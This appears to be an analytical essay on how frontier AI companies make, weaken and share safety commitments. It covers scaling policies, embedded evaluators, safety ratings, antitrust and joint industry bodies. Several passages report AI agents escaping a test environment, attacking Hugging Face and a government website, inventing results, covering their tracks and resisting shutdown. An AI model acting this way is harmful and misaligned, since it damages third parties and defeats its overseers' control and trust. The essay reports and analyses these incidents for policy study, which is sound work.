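In March 2023, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) announced plans to commit publicly to building models above a certain capability only if the company could meet safety standards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

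*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, confirms that Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy like its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight, so the claimed timing fits OpenAI better.

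Imitation isn't the only explanation for this order. All three companies could have taken the idea from METR, which had proposed it. Governments were also pressing for such policies. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to produce one. The summit explains that timing better than a rival's announcement eight months earlier does.

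Anthropic says that members of its founding team had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, so the two companies may also have shared some concerns. That could explain why their frameworks are similar, but not why OpenAI published its own in December 2023. Imitation of Anthropic and government pressure could each explain the timing, and the order of publication isn't enough to tell which mattered.

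More recent evidence suggests that laws matter at least as much as rivalry. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Nearly three years after Anthropic's first policy, the institute was still urging Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full frameworks.

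The low scores in the 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks suggest that companies have also copied the idea of a framework more readily than its contents. Anthropic points to one practice that has spread further, the use of classifiers to block help with biological weapons. These programs screen a model's inputs and outputs, and some competitors now use them much as Anthropic does.

### The embedded evaluator pledge

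Imitation was much faster in September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic had planned in March 2023 to let an outside organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety, but the new pledge gives outsiders much more access to the company's daily work.

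Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who both lead rival companies, backed Amodei's call to slow down on the day he made it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman also said OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. Musk's whole response was "Dario is right", with no commitment from his company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto, who mentions a commitment on evaluators only from OpenAI.

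OpenAI had its own reasons to make the pledge, so it is not clear evidence that the race to the top is working as Anthropic hoped. In July, about 1,200 AI agents running OpenAI's models had escaped a closed test environment, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI therefore needed to reassure people regardless of what Anthropic did. Altman says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that slowing down had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

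Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, Claims Journal reports. He cited the airline industry as a precedent. Altman may have been nearly ready to offer something similar, in which case the essay affected the timing more than the decision.

OpenAI also matched the easiest part of the plan. A company can let evaluators in without consulting anyone, but Amodei's second step requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limit the pace of progress, and his third requires a global agreement. Holland & Knight warns that an agreement among competitors to slow down could break American competition law, because a court might treat it as a restriction on output. Courts allow almost no defence for a bare agreement of that kind, however good its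 purpose. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support, but Trump has rejected the slowdown.

For now, the pledge is a claim about future conduct. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it says. If they can, and if they can publish what they find, they could bring some of AI companies' safety claims closer to measured safety.

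### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment and rewrote the policy. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own.

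Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that it's high. Governments have also done less than Anthropic hoped. And some of the safeguards it expected to need later may be impossible for one company to put in place. The research organisation RAND says that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

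Anthropic also argues that a careful company can make the world less safe by pausing, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described this collective action problem, and Anthropic uses the same term. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company withdrew a firm promise because of something it expected its rivals to do.

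An appendix replaces the old promise with three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
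| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The third commitment makes the race to the top company policy, with the limits one would expect from a business. Anthropic promises to copy a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at no greater expense than the competitor did, but it doesn't promise to wait.

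The second commitment is easy to escape because a single careless competitor cancels it. If there were five competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of having strong safety measures, all five would have them only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The commitments also do not cover the most dangerous case, in which Anthropic is level with a careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but that is a weaker promise than the one it dropped.

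Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had made its safeguards partly dependent on competitors. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

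If OpenAI keeps to those conditions, the clause is less alarming than it sounds. Two companies that each promised to stay safer than the other could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But both could lower them towards those of a third company that had made no such promise, so the least careful developer would still influence the other two.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's rewrite was a response to OpenAI's clause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the change, an Anthropic employee points out that earlier versions already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The employee accepts that people could easily get the impression that the commitments were binding. That impression had helped Anthropic's reputation.

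Competitors can copy a company's weakened safety commitments as easily as its improved ones. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a much angrier blog post, asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

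By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The four companies had also gradually dropped their bans on military uses of their models. Atlas Daily reports that Tegmark blames the companies for the race they now cite as their reason for retreating, because they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law and didn't.

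### The AI Safety Index

Tegmark's institute also produces the closest equivalent to a crash-test rating for AI companies. The July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public material, such as research papers, benchmark results and the reports companies publish with their models. It also surveyed the companies on matters they rarely disclose, including whistleblower protection.

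Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth campaign on AI. Each expert judged the companies against an absolute standard and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades, kept the individual ones confidential and published the results in a two-page summary.

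| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
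| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies scored highest on sharing information and lowest on existential safety, which concerns AI that could escape human control. Letter grades leave out some detail, as crash-test ratings do. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, and Google DeepMind cleared the cutoff for its C by 0.01.

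A crash test subjects every car to the same physical impact, and a car maker can't improve the result by writing a better document. The AI Safety Index, by contrast, grades the company more than the product. It includes models' performance on safety benchmarks, but much of the evidence concerns policies, governance and openness. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. And because the seven experts' individual grades are confidential, an outsider can't tell from the average whether the experts broadly agreed or sharply disagreed.

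Nobody can yet check the grades against real accidents, as Kahane did with crash-test scores, and a catastrophe would come too late to be a useful test. The institute also campaigns on AI, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Its views don't make the grades wrong, but a company that gets an F can say the institute is biased, and there is no independent outcome data to settle the dispute.

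Unlike crash-test ratings, the index usefully encourages companies to publish information. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than in any other area. But a company seeking a better grade may publish more and change nothing else. The institute lists ways for each company to improve its score "with relatively modest effort", and for several companies the first suggestion is to publish a full safety framework. If the framework didn't affect how the company builds its models, publishing it would be designing to the test.

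A good grade also doesn't seem to keep a company from weakening its safety commitments. Two months after getting a C+ in the previous edition, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it then got another C+. The panel objected and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change, but the company still came first. A company can weaken its commitments and keep its rank if the other leading companies weaken theirs too.

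### Marketing and favourable regulation

One criticism of AI companies' talk of safety is that it is advertising. Quartz wrote that Amodei's earlier essay, from January 2026, read partly as a "positioning statement". By September, Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's new essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the sale, but Alberto preferred to take him at his word.

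The other charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Large AI companies could support rules that they already follow and that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to the industry policing itself, particularly under the guidance of the company that is winning. A coordinated slowdown could also help the leading companies stay ahead. Amodei presents it as a way for frontier developers to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

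In reply, Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for well-considered regulation even when this led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and that it has tried to put "prudence over profit". Anthropic also recommends that any system for reviewing developers' safety cases spare smaller companies unnecessary burdens, which partly addresses the complaint about small rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic has already taken towards them.

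What a company has given up for safety is better evidence of its commitment than the essays it publishes. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began releasing Claude only after other public models had narrowed the gap, and so lost a chance to be early in what became an enormous market. The writer thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses by doing so, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

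A safety claim can be true even when the motive behind it is commercial. Ford wanted to sell more cars in 1956, and its customers still got stronger door latches. But AI customers can't see a company's safeguards the way a Ford buyer could see a latch, so they have to trust the company's description. The Future of Life Institute says the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do.

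Even a sincere race to the top on safety may speed up the race to build more capable models. In 2023, Anthropic said it needed to build frontier models because some dangers, and some methods of preventing them, appear only in large models. It acknowledged that this could accelerate the release of dangerous technology. A safety leader also has to be competitive to be worth copying, which pushes its rivals to build more capable models as well as safer ones. thezvi considers this a bad tradeoff because even the industry's best safety practices are still "woefully inadequate", and because a company in second place could set the same example.

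## What AI companies share about safety and what they withhold

An AI company that wants its rivals to copy its safety practices has to show them how those practices work. The leading companies publish a lot of safety research, but they also withhold a lot. They could be withholding it to protect their reputations or trade secrets, to comply with the law, or to keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it.

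Preventing misuse is the most respectable of these reasons for withholding information, so a company has an incentive to cite it whatever its real motive. But each reason should produce a different pattern of disclosure. A company worried about misuse would keep a discovery from the public but might tell its competitors in private. A company guarding a trade secret would mainly want to keep it from competitors, and could more easily tell a regulator or an evaluator who has promised confidentiality. A company protecting its reputation would hide bad results and publish good ones of the same technical kind. A company worried about legal risk would avoid discussing certain subjects with competitors, such as release dates, even if the information were neither secret nor embarrassing.

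### Training on human feedback

Car makers that copied the three-point belt got a safer car, but not a faster or cheaper one. AI safety knowledge is often harder to separate from knowledge of how to build a better product, because customers and safety researchers both want a model that does what people mean.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) set out the method. Its researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. They wanted to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down, because a system may achieve a badly written goal in a way nobody wanted. In one experiment, a person compared about 900 pairs of short clips, choosing which looked more like a backflip, and a simulated robot learned to do one from those choices.

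To train a chatbot this way, a company asks people to compare pairs of answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

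Training a model on human feedback makes its answers more useful as well as more honest and harmless, because people tend to prefer answers with these qualities. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had no such training. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, which it released later that year. A technique that researchers had developed partly for safety helped turn chatbots into a product that people would pay for.

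A company gives up more by sharing a method like this than by sharing a seat belt design, because it loses part of its lead in usefulness as well as safety. The public may also gain less, because if every company's models become both better behaved and more capable, the total danger could rise or fall. Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that other researchers would soon have done something similar.

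OpenAI became more secretive as the commercial stakes rose. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method. The company cited both competition and safety. Competition seems the better explanation, because OpenAI was by then selling the product and a rival would need the omitted details to match it. Safety could still have been a genuine reason if OpenAI feared that giving competitors the details would speed up the race to develop AI.

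Some safety designs are much closer to a seat belt. In early 2025, Anthropic published a paper on "constitutional classifiers", filters meant to stop its model from helping with weapons. In Anthropic's tests, the filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by about 24%. A competitor that copies them therefore gets a model that is safer but slightly worse as a product. Anthropic described the method but did not release the filters. The risk of misuse explains this well, because an attacker with a private copy could keep trying phrasings until one got through, without Anthropic noticing.

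### Tests and their results

Companies can usually share a test method more easily than a training method, because knowing how to check whether a model lies to its users doesn't teach a competitor how to make the model write better software.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates part of this work. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI assistant discovering fraud at the company it works for. One model then simulates the users and software that the tested model interacts with, and another scores the conversation for deception and other bad behaviour. Anthropic tried the tool on 14 models, including its competitors', using 111 situations. Anyone can use the tool, change it or add their own situations.

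Companies rarely publish their most sensitive test questions. In biology, the risk of misuse is enough to explain this, since a list of the hardest steps in making a weapon, with correct answers, would be close to a set of instructions. Many harmless questions stay private too, because a model can learn the answers to a published test. NHTSA can announce the speed and barrier of its crash tests because a car maker has to change the car to pass. An AI company could improve its score by training on the questions, perhaps by accident, without changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

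In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattery, help with misuse and attempts to avoid being shut down. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI examined, among other things, how often models made up facts. In one set of tests, Claude refused up to 70% of the questions when it was unsure, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and got more wrong. Both companies allowed a competitor to publish unflattering results about them, which a company that cared only about its reputation would not do.

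The companies withheld much more than they shared. They tested each other's models that were already on sale, through the ordinary developer service, although each relaxed some of its external safeguards for the tests. Neither gave the other an unreleased model or explained how it had trained the ones it sold. Trade secrecy best explains these limits, and a dispute over access that same summer supports that explanation. At the beginning of August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, which forbid customers from using the service to build a competing product. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons. It was trying to use its contract terms to separate safety work from capability work, which was possible only because the tests required nothing beyond the answers Claude gives any customer.

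AI companies have shared more with an outside body than with each other. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for a report published in May 2026. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a closed test environment, inventing results or covering their tracks. The companies seem to have been more worried about competitors seeing this material than about embarrassment or danger. They probably would not have given it to METR if embarrassment had been their main concern, or if they had thought it too dangerous for any outsider to see.

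### Incidents and near misses

AI companies also share warnings with each other privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse a model, and capabilities that could endanger the public. If one company finds a prompt that bypasses its model's safeguards, it can warn the others before attackers try it on their models.

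The agreement covers warnings but doesn't oblige members to explain how they train models or build safeguards. It also doesn't cover the whole industry. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* noted in July 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier company outside the Forum. One would expect companies worried about misuse to tell competitors but not the public, since publishing a working attack would teach it to everyone. But keeping the warnings private also protects members' reputations and prevents outsiders from judging how much members tell each other.

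The Forum's agreement would not have helped an outside organisation attacked by an AI system. In November 2026, the Australian government released the findings of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. It is not clear why the disclosure fell short. Trade secrecy would be a poor excuse, because the government owned the website and doesn't sell AI models. Concern about reputation and legal risk is a more plausible reason, since OpenAI would have been admitting an intrusion to a body that could punish it.

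Pilots face a similar risk when they report a mistake, so American aviation shields most of them from penalties. Australia may do something similar for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The reviewers recommended exploring such protection. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee then recommended barring regulators from using the information in certain compulsory reports to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish a company for what they found. This would remove one reason to hide an incident from the government, but it would not reduce the fear of bad publicity.

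As Tam explains in *United States*, California law already requires large developers to report critical incidents to the authorities. Those reports do not necessarily reach other AI companies, which are best placed to check whether their own models could cause similar incidents.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

Outsiders can't learn from a published safety framework whether staff follow it when a release is close. Evaluators embedded in the company could find out. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit such evaluators, which could bring out information that companies rarely share.

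The value of the pledges depends on who decides what the evaluators may publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But in October 2026, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private talks. Its two anonymous sources said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take what they had learned to a rival.

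Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

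The companies concede a good deal in these replies. Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic could approve its first reports. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind AI companies already use, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. But the companies' position was changing quickly. According to the two sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control on 5 October, and one person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

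Companies have real reason to fear leaks. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, and METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. The key worked only for public models, and the May attempt to reach internal data failed, but METR treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

One of the proposed protections could make evaluators less useful. Reuters' source said the companies had discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied only to individuals, their organisation could still compare what its teams had found, but if it applied to whole organisations, nobody could privately compare AI companies the way MITRE compares car makers.

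METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, have already worked under a company's rules. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three researchers from the two organisations investigate on its premises. They expected to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back with more complete data after they pointed out gaps. On 26 August they published 91 pages of findings and OpenAI published 37 pages of its own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

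Under the terms set out in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers could describe the scope and conditions of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each removal. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This is a clever arrangement because readers can find out whether something important is missing without learning the confidential details.

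The marked redactions are fairly narrow:

- OpenAI removed some figures connected with the size of the transcripts that the researchers had analysed.
- It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than a hundred, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest.
- It removed part of the name that one agent had given itself.

METR attributes these changes to intellectual property, which is credible. A competitor could use a model's written reasoning to train its own model, and OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons when it began hiding this reasoning from customers in 2024. If OpenAI had been trying to protect its reputation, it would have removed the many embarrassing findings that remain in the published report.

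The limits on the investigation's scope may have mattered more than the redactions. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's plans to prevent another incident. The researchers also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Another AI company would probably want to know about the preventive measures first, but it has only OpenAI's account of them.

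METR did not accept payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but readers have no way to tell whether a sentence was softened to keep a good relationship, whereas redactions are marked.

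More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Companies would still choose their own evaluators, and could choose lenient ones. Congress was considering alternatives in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while two other bills would rely on independent organisations. Government evaluators wouldn't need a company's goodwill to be invited back, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

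### What competition law allows

AI companies sometimes suggest that the law prevents them from cooperating on safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. Antitrust law treats exchanging technical warnings very differently from jointly deciding to slow down.

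Courts allow almost no defence for a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output. Holland & Knight explains that when a restraint is part of a legitimate joint project, courts instead apply the "rule of reason", under which they weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. The legal risk therefore depends heavily on how an agreement is worded and structured. Companies that fund safety research together but decide separately when to release their models face much lower legal risk than companies that agree to slow down.

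The nearest official guidance is a 2014 cybersecurity statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the agencies thought that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers information such as the signs of an attack and the measures that stop it, but not prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans.

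Much of what AI companies would need to tell each other resembles the first group. A company could describe a flaw in a model, a criminal's method of misusing it, an incident or a defence without mentioning its business plans. According to the analysis, discussions of capabilities, spending on training, release dates and the pace of progress are much closer to the line, because companies compete on all of these. Customers lose something if every company delays a better model by six months, even if the delay makes them safer.

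Some safety standards could also limit competition. If companies agreed not to release any model that can break into well-defended systems until it had passed certain tests, the agreement would delay products, and the companies that wrote it could choose tests that a smaller rival can't afford. Regulators have some reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 American car makers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of using technical cooperation to avoid competing, by agreeing to hold back anti-pollution equipment.

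Officials have shown little interest in an exemption. According to the analysis on Mondaq, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from challengers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any frontier company that had a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. It can already review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue.

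Such guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits, although a court might find it persuasive. Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed one on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the four companies of an illegal agreement that reduces the value of paid subscriptions. (SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI.) Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

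The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint. The case may be hard to prove, because publicly supporting an essay seems very different from agreeing how much to slow down and when. The lawsuit could still affect what companies are willing to discuss, since a cautious lawyer might now advise an executive not to praise a competitor's safety proposal. Amodei had foreseen part of the problem. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which is less than the broad exemption Law360 describes.

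Competition law is therefore a good explanation for why the companies have made no firm agreement on pace, but not for most of what they withhold. Without any exemption, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and the Forum's members agreed to exchange warnings. The law also doesn't prevent a company from publishing its own test results. Lawyers and officials hadn't settled the harder cases by November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection.

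### Joint bodies in December 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI companies made several joint promises that could lead them to share more about safety. The three most relevant differ in who takes part and what they leave undecided.

| | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | White House accord | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Signed in September 2026 | Signed in November 2026 |
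| Companies | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Ten, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere |
| Main content | Standards for testing, incident reports and outside auditors | Internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by the board | Some independent testing, early warnings and common technical standards |
| Unsettled | Enforcement powers | How outside reviews should work | Enforcement |

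Hassabis first proposed the Standards Authority in July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers with industry funding and government oversight. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass the tests to sell a model in the United States. Most board members would be independent experts. According to TechCentral, Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models.

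OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for frontier AI. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies had originally wanted government oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. One news aggregator has since reported that the body has launched, but this is unconfirmed.

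Without the government, the Authority would copy FINRA's funding but not its public supervision. It would also be open to the charge of collusion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but antitrust officials should look closely at a standard for releasing models written by the three companies that smaller firms most want to catch. A common standard for incident reports carries less antitrust risk, and it could do more to help companies share safety information, provided that the reports reach competitors.

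The White House accord is voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a sign that the United States will continue to rely on self-regulation. It became more specific on 3 December 2026, when officials met the companies and the White House announced dates, as Reuters reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
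- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

None of these deadlines requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or share them with competitors. An auditor could discover a serious weakness that every company shares and report it only to the company paying for the audit. The accord may well make individual companies more careful, but under these terms it does little to help them learn from each other.

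The signatories of the Paris declaration promise more openness. BetaKit reports that they agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, to give early warnings, and to shut systems down when something goes wrong. Canada, France and four other countries signed it too, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. As members of the Frontier Model Forum, Google and Meta had already agreed to exchange some warnings privately with other companies, so their absence mainly affects what the public and governments learn.

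In December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft accepted ten more principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as core principles for "responsible development". A company can sign such general principles without sharing test results, incident records or working methods with competitors.
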